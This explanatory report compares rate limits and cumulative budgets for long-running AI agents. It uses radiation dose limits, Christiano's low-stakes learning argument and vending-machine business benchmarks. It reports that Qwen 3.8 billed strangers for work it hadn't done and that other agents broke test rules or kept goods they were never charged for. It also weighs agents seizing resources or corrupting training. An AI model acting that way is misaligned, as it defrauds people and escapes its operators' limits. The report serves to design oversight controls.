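# Rate limits and cumulative budgets for long-running AI agents

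## The two kinds of limit and what each one bounds

Rate limits and cumulative budgets restrict how much of a resource an AI agent may use while it works. The resource can be money, computing time, calls to an outside service or anything else that can be counted. A rate limit, or per-period cap, limits what the agent may use in any one period, such as a day, and renews with the next period. A cumulative budget limits the total the agent may ever use. For a job of known length, an operator can set both to allow the same total. If the job has no fixed end, the total allowed under the rate limit keeps growing for as long as the agent works, while the budget stays fixed.

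### Agents, runs, sessions and horizons

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) defines an agent as a system with a goal, a memory that persists between interactions, an interface through which it observes and acts, and a generator that works out courses of action while the program is running. This definition excludes a robot that follows a path its engineers set in advance and a language model that keeps no memory. Outside limits are so useful for agents because of the generator. An engineer can often read an ordinary program and estimate what it will spend, but nobody can inspect an agent's course of action before the agent produces it.

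A run is one continuous execution of an agent. At Monks, an agency owned by S4 Capital, some runs last 36 to 48 hours unsupervised, and sizable projects take several days, according to Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. A session is a stretch of work that a user can close and later resume with saved memory or files.

An agent can persist for months, across many runs. Cloudflare's developer guide *Long-running agents* describes an agent that exists continuously but runs intermittently. A message or a scheduled alarm wakes it, the platform loads its saved state, the agent does its work, and it hibernates after about two idle minutes. An agent can also start child agents that outlive it, as Foster points out, which makes it even harder to say when whatever the limit applies to has ended.

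The horizon is the length of time over which a limit has to hold. It is unbounded if nobody sets an end. OpenAI has tested a mode with no set end for its coding agent Codex. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), relaying a report in Wired, described an agent that keeps running until someone explicitly puts it to sleep and that creates follow-up tasks for itself across sessions. An operator who writes "$3,000" into a configuration file therefore has to specify what the sum applies to. If it resets with every session, it limits spending within each session but not the total across sessions.

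### Holding caps, deadlines and the word "budget"

Two other restrictions, holding caps and deadlines, are easy to mistake for a limit on total use. A holding cap limits how much the agent may have at one time. If a purchasing agent has a prepaid account that never contains more than $500 but is topped up whenever it runs low, the agent can obey a $500 holding cap and still spend any amount in total. A deadline is a time after which the agent may do nothing more. By itself, it doesn't limit how much the agent uses before then.

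Commercial documentation uses "budget" for limits that renew. Cloudflare (2026) announced dollar budgets for AI Gateway, a service that routes companies' requests to AI models. These budgets track cumulative spend over a day, a week or a month, and either reset at a fixed time or use a rolling window. In the terms used here, a budget of $500 a month is a rate limit with a long period. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends budgets per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, with further cutoffs per session. Neither document describes a budget for the agent's whole lifetime.

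In AWS's scheme, the per-cycle limit catches a runaway loop, the per-task limit catches too much work inside one request, and the per-day limit catches sustained high usage. An agent that spends $99 a day under a $100 daily cap trips none of these limits, however long it runs.

Foster distinguishes limits from budgets differently. In that paper, the operating system imposes a resource limit without regard to what the program is for, while a budget is a constraint that the agent reasons about and may negotiate over. This report uses both words to mean ceilings, whether or not the agent takes notice of them.

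### The two inequalities

Write U(t) for the amount the agent has used from the start up to time t. A rate limit has a steady rate r and a burst allowance b, which is the amount the agent may use at once before the steady rate binds. Under it,

U(t) ≤ b + rt.

Under a cumulative budget B,

U(t) ≤ B at every t.

After t periods, the rate limit caps total use at b + rt, while the budget caps it at B. If B is larger than b, the two caps are equal at t = (B − b)/r, and after that the rate limit permits more total use than the budget does. This eventually happens for any r above zero. Before that point, the budget is the looser limit because it doesn't restrict speed, and on its own it would let the agent use all of B in the first minute.

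A rate limit of this form also bounds use between any two moments s < t, so that U(t) − U(s) ≤ b + r(t − s). The budget guarantees only that use over any interval, long or short, stays within B. If an operator imposes both limits, total use by time t is at most min(b + rt, B). A rate limit with a deadline T also caps total use at b + rT, as a cumulative budget of that size would, but extending the deadline raises the cap.

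These inequalities hold only if something outside the agent checks each use before it happens. AWS calls for checks before each call instead of alerts afterwards, and places them outside the agent's control loop so that a manipulated prompt cannot bypass them. The check must also include the price of the next item. If a limiter checks only that spending is still below $3,000 before allowing a $400 order, the agent can finish at almost $3,400. In general, such a limiter caps spending at B plus the cost of the largest single item.

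### A purchasing agent on $100 a day, or on $3,000 in total

Take an agent that buys supplies for an office. Its owner is choosing between a cap of $100 a day, renewing at midnight, and a budget of $3,000 in total. The most it can have spent by the close of each day, counting ten years as 3,650 days, is this:

| Close of day | $100 a day | $3,000 in total | Both limits together |
|---|---|---|---|
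| 1 | $100 | $3,000 | $100 |
| 30 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 365 | $36,500 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 3,650 | $365,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The $100 daily cap and the $3,000 cumulative budget allow the same total spending on day 30. (With b and r both at $100, the formula gives t = 29, the morning of day 30, when the thirtieth allowance opens.) To limit spending to $3,000 over a year with a daily cap alone, an owner has to lower the cap to about $8.20. Over ten years the cap has to be 82 cents, and for a run with no end, no positive cap is low enough. Whether $36,500 spread over a year is worse than $3,000 in one morning depends on whether the harm fades or builds up.

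The sums in the example are small for heavy users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At the median rate, $3,000 lasts a day and a quarter.

A daily cap can also be ambiguous, because "day" can mean a calendar day or an agent workday, which OpenAI counts as eight hours of continuous agent work. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents at OpenAI had gone from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day. At the higher rate, a cap of $100 per agent workday would allow $570 per researcher per calendar day.

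On a 48-hour run like those at Monks, the daily cap is still much the tighter limit, and this changes only for agents that stay in service past the first month. There is reason to expect more of those, because agents can handle longer pieces of work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this as a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the figure measures difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite, in which only 31 of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) counted in January were eight hours or longer. A November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable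 Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a second-hand figure of about one human work week for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The figure is also uncertain, because ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, though the doubling time barely changes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. That is a fair objection to forecasts built on the benchmark, but it weakens the case for limits much less, because an agent that fails at its task still spends money.

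### Fixed windows, sliding windows and token buckets

Engineers implement rate limits in three common forms, which differ in how much they let through over a short span.

A fixed window counts use inside intervals aligned to the clock and resets the counter to zero when each interval ends. Appwrite, a company that provides server software for app developers, gives the example of a client limited to 100 requests a minute. The client can send 100 requests at the very end of one minute and 100 at the very start of the next, so 200 arrive within a couple of seconds without breaking the rule. The purchasing agent can likewise spend $100 at 23:59 and another $100 at midnight. Over longer periods, the excess never exceeds one day's allowance. Any stretch of T whole days touches at most T + 1 calendar days, so the agent can spend at most $100 × (T + 1) in it, and the extra $100 matters less as the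 stretch gets longer. Appwrite also notes that all blocked clients are unblocked at the same instant, so those that retry on a timer pile up just after the reset.

A sliding window counts use over a trailing period, such as the last 24 hours, regardless of the calendar date. The exact version records every use, so its storage grows with the number of uses. Many systems instead use an estimate that needs only two counts, one for the previous fixed window and one for the current one. Upstash, a database provider, gives an example with a limit of 10 requests a minute. Four requests came in the previous minute, and five have come in the current minute, which is 15 seconds old. The trailing minute still includes the last 45 seconds of the previous one, so the system estimates 4 × 45/60 = 3 requests from that period, adds the 5 to get 8, and admits the next request.

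The estimate assumes that requests in the previous window were evenly spaced, and a client can exploit that. If the cap is 100 requests a minute and the client sends 100 in the last second of one minute, the counter gradually admits more during the next, about 50 by the half-minute and nearly 100 by the end. The client can therefore exceed the cap, with close to 200 requests in sixty seconds, but it cannot send them all within two seconds, as it could with a fixed window.

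A token bucket holds a stock of permissions, called tokens, which are unrelated to the text tokens that language models process. The code in *Rate Limiting Patterns*, written for the Redis database, first refills the bucket by adding the elapsed time multiplied by the refill rate, up to the bucket's capacity. If the bucket then holds at least one token, the code removes one and allows the request. Otherwise, it refuses the request.

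The first inequality holds because the bucket starts with at most b tokens, gains at most rt more by time t, and loses one with each use without ever going below zero, so total use cannot exceed b + rt. The same argument works from any later starting time, because the bucket never holds more than b tokens. Capacity limits the size of a burst and the refill rate limits the long-run average, and the operator can set the two independently.

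Switching from one form to another changes b. It leaves r alone, and r is what produced the $36,500.

### Letting unused allowance roll over

In a fixed window, any unused allowance expires when the window ends. With a limit of $100 a day, an agent that buys nothing from Monday to Saturday still has only $100 to spend on Sunday. Owners may find this wasteful and let the remainder carry forward.

If the unspent allowance carries forward without limit, the total is still capped at $100 times the number of days elapsed, but spending over a short stretch no longer has a fixed cap. After thirty idle days the agent can spend $3,000 in an afternoon, and after an idle year $36,500. No fixed b satisfies the inequality between two moments any longer, because the saved amount grows with the idle time.

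Rollover also raises the amount that an intermittent agent, such as one that hibernates between tasks, can spend. An agent that wakes one day in ten can spend about $3,650 a year if unused allowance lapses, but the full $36,500 with unlimited rollover.

Capping the carry-over restores the bound and produces a token bucket whose capacity is the cap. If the bucket holds seven days' allowance, b is $700 and r is $100 a day, so the agent can spend at most $37,200 in its first year, even if the bucket starts full. The capacity deserves as much thought as the rate, because a full $3,000 bucket lets the agent spend as much on the first morning as the $3,000 budget would, and then adds $100 every day.

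## Choosing the kind of limit from the kind of harm

An operator choosing between a rate limit and a cumulative budget should first ask whether the harm depends on how fast the agent is acting or on how much it has done in total. If an agent overloads a server with requests, the service slows down for everyone else and recovers soon after the requests stop. This is a flow harm, which a rate limit addresses directly. If an agent discloses ten customers' home addresses a day, 3,650 customers have lost some privacy after a year. This is a stock harm, which a lower daily limit would only postpone but a cumulative budget would cap. Many harms build up but also fade, so they fall between the two.

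### Stocks that fade and stocks that don't

Let S(t) be the amount of harm outstanding after t periods. The agent adds r in each period, and a fraction d of what is already there disappears. Then

S(t + 1) = (1 − d)S(t) + r.

If the stock starts at zero, S(t) = (r/d)(1 − (1 − d)^t) when d is positive, and S(t) = rt when d is zero. When d is positive, (1 − d)^t shrinks towards zero, so the stock settles at r/d, where the amount that fades each period equals the amount the agent adds.

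Suppose an agent sends 20 unwanted messages a day to customers' inboxes. If the customers delete a tenth of the remaining messages each day, d is 0.1. If the agent instead posts the messages in a public archive that nobody clears, d is zero.

| Day | Outstanding, fading by 10% a day | Outstanding, never fading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 | 104 | 140 |
| 30 | 192 | 600 |
| 365 | 200 | 7,300 |
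| 3,650 | 200 | 73,000 |

An owner who can tolerate at most H outstanding messages can set r to dH in the first case and leave the limit in place indefinitely. With a burst allowance of b, the stock can exceed H but not b + r/d. In the second case, no positive rate limit keeps the stock below H indefinitely, so the owner needs a cumulative budget of H.

The fading fraction matters a great deal and is hard to estimate early. At 1% a day, the stock would settle at 2,000 instead of 200 and take 69 days to get halfway there. After 30 days it would stand at about 521, against 600 with no fading at all, so an operator with a month of data could barely tell the two apart. On a run much shorter than 1/d periods, the operator may as well treat the harm as permanent.

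The formula also assumes that harm fades faster when more of it is outstanding, but cleanup often has a fixed capacity. If one employee can remove at most 15 messages a day, an agent that sends 20 leaves five behind every day, or 1,825 after a year, while an agent limited to 15 leaves none. A limit set even slightly above the cleanup capacity therefore lets the stock grow without end. A stock that the agent can reinvest, such as money, can grow faster than rt.

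### Annual and career limits on radiation

Radiation protection limits both the rate and the total dose, and the bodies that set these limits have published their reasons. They measure dose in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that accounts for the biological damage done by different kinds of radiation. According to the Health Physics Society's *What is the basis for the ICRP limit*, radiation affects health in two main ways. Deterministic effects, which are often acute, appear only above a threshold dose, while stochastic effects, mainly cancer, can follow any dose. For stochastic effects, regulators use the linear no-threshold model, in which risk rises in proportion to dose, so no dose is entirely safe and each one adds permanently to the risk.

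The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends annual limits on radiation dose rather than a lifetime budget. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives them as 20 mSv a year for workers, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year, and 1 mSv a year for the public. The Health Physics Society explains that the commission derived the workers' limit from a lifetime total, judging about 1,000 mSv over a working life to be tolerable and converting that to 20 mSv a year, which implies a career of 50 years. The annual limit can stand in for a lifetime budget because people retire. An agent has no end date unless its operator sets one, and without one a rate limit does not cap the total.

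The five-year average has the same weakness as any fixed window. If the periods are fixed blocks, a worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one block and the first two of the next, for a total of 200 mSv in four years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed a rule with a sliding window. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) describes a procedure that would let a worker receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if the total for that year and the preceding four stays within five times the annual limit.

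Workers in the United States may receive 5 rem (50 mSv) a year, which would come to 2,500 mSv over 50 years. Few people are meant to get near that, because plant operators must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now wants to drop that duty, and the change could take effect early in 2027, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). The proposal leaves the annual limits unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), so protection would depend more on those limits. Someone who sets limits for an agent has to rely on the numerical limit from the start, unless the agent has some other reason to use less than its allowance.

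Astronauts do have a lifetime budget. NASA's *Design for Ionizing Radiation Protection* (2023) gives a career limit of 600 mSv, the same for all ages and sexes. NASA chose it to keep the average added risk of dying from cancer below 3%, which it considers comparable to the risks of smoking or lack of exercise. Before a mission, it adds the projected dose to everything the astronaut has received on earlier flights, so the check covers the next exposure before it happens. An annual limit on the ICRP's scale would hardly be workable in deep space. NASA requires habitats for missions of more than 60 days to keep the dose from cosmic rays below 1.3 mSv a day in free space. At that rate an astronaut would pass 20 mSv in about 15 days and 600 mSv in about 15 months. (The comparison is rough, because NASA calculates the dose in its own way.)

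The career limit alone would allow an astronaut to receive all 600 mSv in one afternoon, so NASA also requires enough shielding to keep the dose from a severe solar storm below 250 mSv, chiefly to prevent acute illness. Its limits for individual organs also differ in the periods they cover. The blood-forming organs have 30-day and one-year limits but no career limit, which fits a tissue that can recover between exposures. The heart and arteries have the same two limits plus a career limit.

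A lifetime limit can also grow with time. Windows to the Universe's *Radiation Dose Limits (mSv) for the Rest of Us* lists an annual limit of 50 mSv from a US advisory council and a lifetime guideline of 10 mSv for each year of age. Under the guideline, a worker who starts at 20 with no previous exposure can receive 200 mSv, but the annual limit prevents the worker from receiving it all at once. After five years at 50 mSv, the worker reaches the guideline and can receive only 10 mSv a year after that. The lifetime guideline is therefore a rate limit with a large burst allowance, and the total it permits has no fixed ceiling.

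All this depends on whether the damage adds up, which scientists still dispute. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) reports that researchers at Idaho National Laboratory reject the linear model for low doses, arguing that cells repair the damage. They recommend annual limits of 50 mSv for workers and 5 mSv for the public. If they are right, slow exposure is more like the messages that customers delete than the ones in the archive. Mondaq reports that the NRC considered a threshold-based system but rejected it because the evidence doesn't support a dose below which radiation is categorically safe. An operator who can't tell whether an agent's harm fades would do well to assume, as the NRC does, that it doesn't, since a mistake would only make the budget tighter than necessary.

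The career limit also restricts something countable that stands in for the harm. NASA's earlier standard limited the risk of death itself, and the National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021) describes NASA's plan to keep that risk as the basis but state the limit as a dose. Similarly, operators of agents can count messages or dollars, but they have to work out separately how much harm each one does.

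### Loss before anyone steps in

The best argument for rate limits is that people notice mistakes and stop them. Let R be the response time, measured from the start of the unwanted behaviour until someone stops it. Under a rate limit, the loss is at most b + rR, however long the agent has been in service. If the office purchasing agent with a $100 daily cap starts buying the wrong things and its owner stops it a week later, it has wasted at most $800. A cumulative budget gives no such protection early on, when most of the money is still unspent.

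Popov, a media executive, gives an example from advertising in *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*. A brand gives an agent $200,000, and the agent starts moving the money into an untested mix of television and retail advertising at $1,000 an hour. The first sales figures that can be used to judge the change arrive after 48 hours. By then, assuming no burst allowance, the agent has committed 48 × $1,000 = $48,000. With only the total budget as a limit, it could have committed all $200,000.

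The response time in this calculation has to include all the time until the spending stops. Popov points out that the first figures are only an estimate with error bars. If the brand waits another 48 hours for a clearer answer, the exposure doubles to $96,000. Stopping also doesn't recover money the agent has already committed. An agent that changes its bids, audiences and channels at once can lose money on the same bad guess in several budgets, so the operator has to add up the rates across all of them.

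Popov proposes a separate "risk budget", the most an agent may commit to an untested change before it produces agreed evidence or gets fresh approval. With a risk budget of $12,000, the agent in the example would spend for 12 hours and then wait 36 for the results. A rate limit of $250 an hour would also cap spending at $12,000 over those 48 hours, but it would slow down spending already shown to be worthwhile. If the evidence comes late, an agent with a risk budget pauses by default and stays under the cap, while an agent with only the rate limit could spend another $250 for every extra hour.

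The formula gives the loss from one mistake. If an agent makes ten separate mistakes a year and each costs $48,000 before anyone stops it, the loss is $480,000 a year for as long as the agent runs. Over a long run, the case for rate limits therefore depends on whether corrections make later mistakes rarer.

### The low-stakes setting

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has worked out what repeated correction could achieve when stakes are low. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of an AI system's decisions matters much, and only its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system is important.

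In the formal version, the system makes T decisions. Let V_t(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the system produces output y at step t and behaves as intended at every later step. The damage bound ρ is the largest possible difference in V_t between two outputs. It includes a decision's lasting effects, so low stakes allow permanent harm as long as each decision causes only a little. The latency k is the delay in learning, counted in decisions, so developers can train the system on all data up to step t before it makes decision t + k. The goal is a total value within O(ρk√T) of what a well-behaved system would have achieved, where O means "up to a constant factor".

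The product ρk has the same role as rR in the advertising example. It is the damage per decision multiplied by the number of decisions the system makes before anyone can correct it. An operator can reduce k with a rate limit on decisions and ρ with a cap on the size of each one. These limits are one way to make a situation low-stakes when it wouldn't be otherwise.

The proof begins by splitting the total shortfall into steps. V_t is calculated assuming good behaviour after step t, so the value of the actual output at step t equals the value of the intended output at step t + 1. The shortfalls at each step therefore add up exactly to the difference between the actual and intended results. If every step fell short by the full ρ, the total would be ρT, and training has to bring it below that. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a model a little at a time to reduce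 a numerical measure of its errors, called the loss. If the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no separate, shallower dips, the total shortfall provably grows only with √T.

Take ρ as $1, k as 100 decisions and the unknown constant as 1:

| Decisions | Bound on the total shortfall | Bound on the average per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $0.10 |
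| 100,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0.01 |

The bound in the first row adds no information, because 10,000 decisions that can each lose at most $1 can't lose more than $10,000. After that, the average bound per decision falls toward zero, since it equals ρk/√T. The bound on the total, ρk√T, grows much more slowly than under a rate limit without learning, but it eventually exceeds any fixed budget.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the kind of shortfall. If the system earns $2 per decision, an average loss of one cent hardly matters, and the million dollars is small compared with the $200 million it has earned. But if the shortfall consists of disclosed medical records, later good decisions don't make them private again. The operator still needs a cumulative budget for a stock harm that can't be offset by gains elsewhere, even if learning works perfectly.

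The result also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have, as Christiano acknowledges. He replies that the difficulty of training them also holds back the well-behaved model used for comparison, which is plausible but not proven. Developers must also have a correct objective that scores each decision by its real consequences. Nobody can compute those exactly, and some depend on facts that take years to emerge. The system must also be unable to do something drastic and irreversible, such as corrupting the training process or seizing control of resources, before retraining corrects its behavior.

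The proof's setting also doesn't fit many operators because they rent a model from another company and can't retrain it. They can limit the loss from one mistake by changing the model's instructions or switching it off, but the proof gives no reason to expect that this makes the next mistake less likely. If mistakes recur at a steady rate, the total loss grows in proportion to T.

### When correction fails

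If nobody recognises the harm, the response time has no end, so b + rR sets no limit. Suppose a supplier overcharges the purchasing agent by $10 a day and the agent spends its full $100 daily cap. The overcharge stays within the cap, so it can continue indefinitely, and the owner loses $3,650 a year. A cumulative budget of $3,000 would run out after 30 days, when the overcharge has cost $300. The budget doesn't detect the overcharge, but it stops the agent until somebody decides whether to grant more money, and that person may look at the invoices.

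People sometimes recognise a harm only after it is too late to prevent it. For example, a small increase in cancer from low doses of radiation is very hard to detect because about 40% of people in the United States develop cancer at some point, as David Brenner of Columbia University told Texas Public Radio. A regulator who waited for extra cancers before reducing exposure would act years late, if at all, so regulators limit the dose, which they can measure immediately. Operators of AI agents can similarly limit the number of records an agent discloses, which they can count without waiting for someone to misuse one.

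Christiano's own example is harder to handle. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still cause enormous trouble there if people couldn't understand what the systems were doing. The situation would get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of which anyone could recognise as harmful. Every step would be within ρ, and people would have plenty of time to respond. But the people scoring the decisions would approve the bad ones, so the assumption of a correct objective would fail. Retraining could then reinforce the decline.

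A cumulative budget would help against a gradual decline only if it counted something that rose as the situation got worse. If the decline came from agents slowly acquiring access to more systems, a lifetime cap on new permissions would stop it at a known point, even if each permission looked reasonable when granted, but a cap on spending would not. Whoever sets the budget has to guess in advance which quantity matters, though this is easier than judging each step correctly as it comes.

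Neither a rate limit nor a cumulative budget is enough when a single permitted act can do intolerable, irreversible harm. Even if the chance of such an act is small and fixed at each step, the chance that one occurs grows over a long run.

In the table below, H is the most harm the operator can tolerate at one time, in the same units as the agent's use.

| How the harm behaves | Limit to choose | How to set it |
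|---|---|---|
| It ends when the activity ends | Rate limit | Keep both b and r within what the affected system can absorb |
| It builds up and fades by a known fraction d per period | Rate limit | b + r/d no higher than H |
| It builds up and doesn't fade, or nobody knows whether it fades | Cumulative budget | B no higher than H |
| It is recoverable, and someone will reliably stop it within time R | Rate limit | b + rR no higher than the acceptable loss from one mistake |
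| It does damage when fast and also builds up | Both | Set the rate for the fast harm and the budget for the total |
| One act can cause more than H | Neither is enough | Block the act or require approval each time |

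## What an agent can build up under a per-period cap

An agent that saves its allowance can build up a large holding without ever exceeding a per-period cap. If the agent can't use the holding to get more, the most it can build up is the cap multiplied by the number of periods, so $100 a day comes to $36,500 a year. Copied customer records add up this way, because having a thousand of them doesn't usually make the next one easier to get. Money and computing power can build up faster, because an agent can use what it already has to get more.

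### Growth by reinvestment

Let r be the amount the cap allows the agent to add each year, g the yearly growth rate and H(T) the holdings after T years. A dollar that the agent adds at time s has T − s years left to grow, so it becomes e^(g(T − s)) dollars. Adding up all the contributions from the start to time T gives

H(T) = r(e^(gT) − 1)/g.

This is the worst case for an agent that starts with nothing, saves its full allowance and reinvests continuously. If it has sub-agents that each get an allowance, r is the total for all of them. If r is $36,500 a year and g is 10%, the agent has about $627,000 after ten years, of which $365,000 came from its owner. As g approaches zero, the formula approaches rT, the sum of the allowances.

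Unlike a harm that fades, holdings that grow never level off. Once they exceed r/g, the yearly cap divided by the growth rate (here $365,000), they earn more in a year than the cap allows the agent to add. Reaching that point takes ln 2/g years, or just under seven at 10% growth, whatever the cap. If the owner then stopped the allowance, the holdings would still grow by more than $36,500 a year.

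A cumulative budget on the owner's payments doesn't limit the agent's holdings either. A single payment B growing at a continuously compounded rate g becomes Be^(gT) after time T, so $3,000 at 10% a year becomes about $445,000 in fifty years.

| After | $100 a day, no growth | $100 a day, growing at 10% | $3,000 once, growing at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $36,500 | $38,400 | $3,316 |
| 10 years | $365,000 | $627,000 | $8,155 |
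| 30 years | $1.1 million | $7.0 million | $60,300 |
| 50 years | $1.8 million | $53.8 million | $445,000 |

The owner can make the budget stricter by counting every purchase, including those the agent pays for out of its own earnings. This limits an agent that trades. If it buys drinks at $1.50 and sells them at $2, a $3,000 budget lets it take in at most $4,000 before it has to stop. But the stricter budget doesn't limit growth that requires no further purchases. If the agent buys a share in a fund that reinvests its own dividends, only the initial purchase counts against the budget.

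No growth rate stays constant for fifty years, because good opportunities run out as the holdings get larger. But the owner usually can't tell in advance when they will run out, and 10% may be far too low for a small business in its first year.

### What agents have earned from a starting balance

Most of the evidence on whether agents can make money grow comes from simulations. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine business, which involves very simple tasks, and found that their performance often got worse over long periods. The paper also notes that the ability to acquire capital could serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones.

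The current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent looks for suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Simulated customers respond to price, season and weather. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and others go out of business. The machine's location costs $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

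In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, 31 times its starting balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Running a model for a simulated year cost between $104, for GPT-6 Sol, and $810, for GPT-6 Astra.

Astra's 31-fold gain is a poor guide to g over a longer run, because one vending machine serves a limited number of customers and more money in the account doesn't bring in more of them. If an agent could repeat that gain every year, it would turn $500 into about $15 million in three years, which is more than any vending machine could earn. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, so the best agents are still far from the machine's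 limit.

Similar tests also tend to fix the size of the business. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of one online store, one cross-border shop and one supermarket, as well as a simulation with up to four online stores. In a test with only one shop, an agent can't compound its profits by opening more, as a real business would. Inc. Russia reports that Claude Opus 5 began selling goods wholesale and planned to install a second machine, although the rules gave it only one.

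Agents have done much worse in real businesses. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office and nearly succeeded, but failed in curious ways. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* reports more than $14,000 in sales from seven real vending machines and notes that this figure is not profit.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a full shop in San Francisco. It gave Luna, the agent in charge, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop soon lost about $13,000, according to a Bloomberg report cited in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, and Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. It was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A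 Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Agents that chose their own line of business did no better. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all 15 businesses shown in early December 2026 had lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and they had made 12 sales in total. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that received $300 each and had no revenue after 72 hours. They spent about $360 of the $2,100 on real transactions, but running the models cost around $2,800, which would not have counted toward a limit on the agents' own money. One agent, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, but if anyone had paid, the agent's holdings would have risen without using its allowance.

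The simulation leaves out much of what makes a real business hard, such as having to attract customers, which the simulated machine has from the first day. Models also recognise the test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reported that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered from the benchmark's paper that every product had a price elasticity and a base level of sales. The model still came only twelfth. It suspected suppliers and complaining customers of being part of the test, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers regard the results more as individual observations than as a firm basis for ranking models.

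In the real trials that report a profit or loss, g has been negative, so someone setting a limit for a month needn't worry much about compounding. But a limit that has to hold for years may outlast the model. One of Andon Market's founders told KTVU that the company would switch to better models as they came out, so g could become positive during the three-year lease without anyone reconsidering the limits.

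### Holding caps and end dates

Only a holding cap or an end date bounds growth that comes from the holdings themselves.

Suppose a program outside the agent's control checks the agent's account every night and returns anything above $3,000 to the owner. At 10% annual growth, the owner collects about $300 a year, and the agent never has more than $3,000 plus one day's growth of about 82 cents. A higher growth rate would earn the owner more, but the agent would still start each day with at most $3,000. The holdings can't compound because the program removes the earnings each night. If the agent is allowed to spend the $300 instead of returning it, the owner may also need a cumulative budget.

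It is hard to count everything the agent has. A cap on its bank balance leaves out goods in storage, advance payments to suppliers and money owed to it. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it was never charged for, which added to its holdings without reducing its bank balance. Loans also complicate the count. Luna applied for one, according to bzh.life. An agent with $3,000 of its own and a $30,000 loan has a net worth of $3,000 but controls $33,000, so the cap should apply to everything the agent controls, without subtracting its debts.

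An end date requires the agent to hand back its holdings at a set time. At 10% a year, $3,000 grows to at most $8,155 after ten years. An end date also limits what an agent can gain just by waiting, even if it holds nothing. But the bound is only as accurate as the estimate of the growth rate g. At 50% a year, $3,000 would reach $445,000 in ten years, the same as in fifty years at 10%, because growth depends only on the product gT.

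When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for loans to young tradesmen at 5% interest. He calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 and lend out the rest for another hundred years, after which it would have just over £4 million. The funds fell short of that, partly because too few tradesmen borrowed on his terms, but in 1990 Boston still had about $5 million and Philadelphia about $2 million.

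Franklin chose his own end date, but Britain's Parliament set limits for others after Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to accumulate until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. The courts upheld his will, but the Accumulations Act 1800 restricted accumulation under later settlements to one of a few periods, such as the life of the person who made the settlement or 21 years after that person's death. At 5% a year, money grows 2.8-fold in 21 years and about 17,000-fold in 200.

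The Act limited time but not size, so a very rich person could still leave a very large fund. In 2009, Parliament lifted the restriction for most new private trusts in England and Wales but kept a 21-year limit for charities. Private trusts must end anyway, usually after 125 years, while a charity can last forever.

### Small changes against a moving baseline

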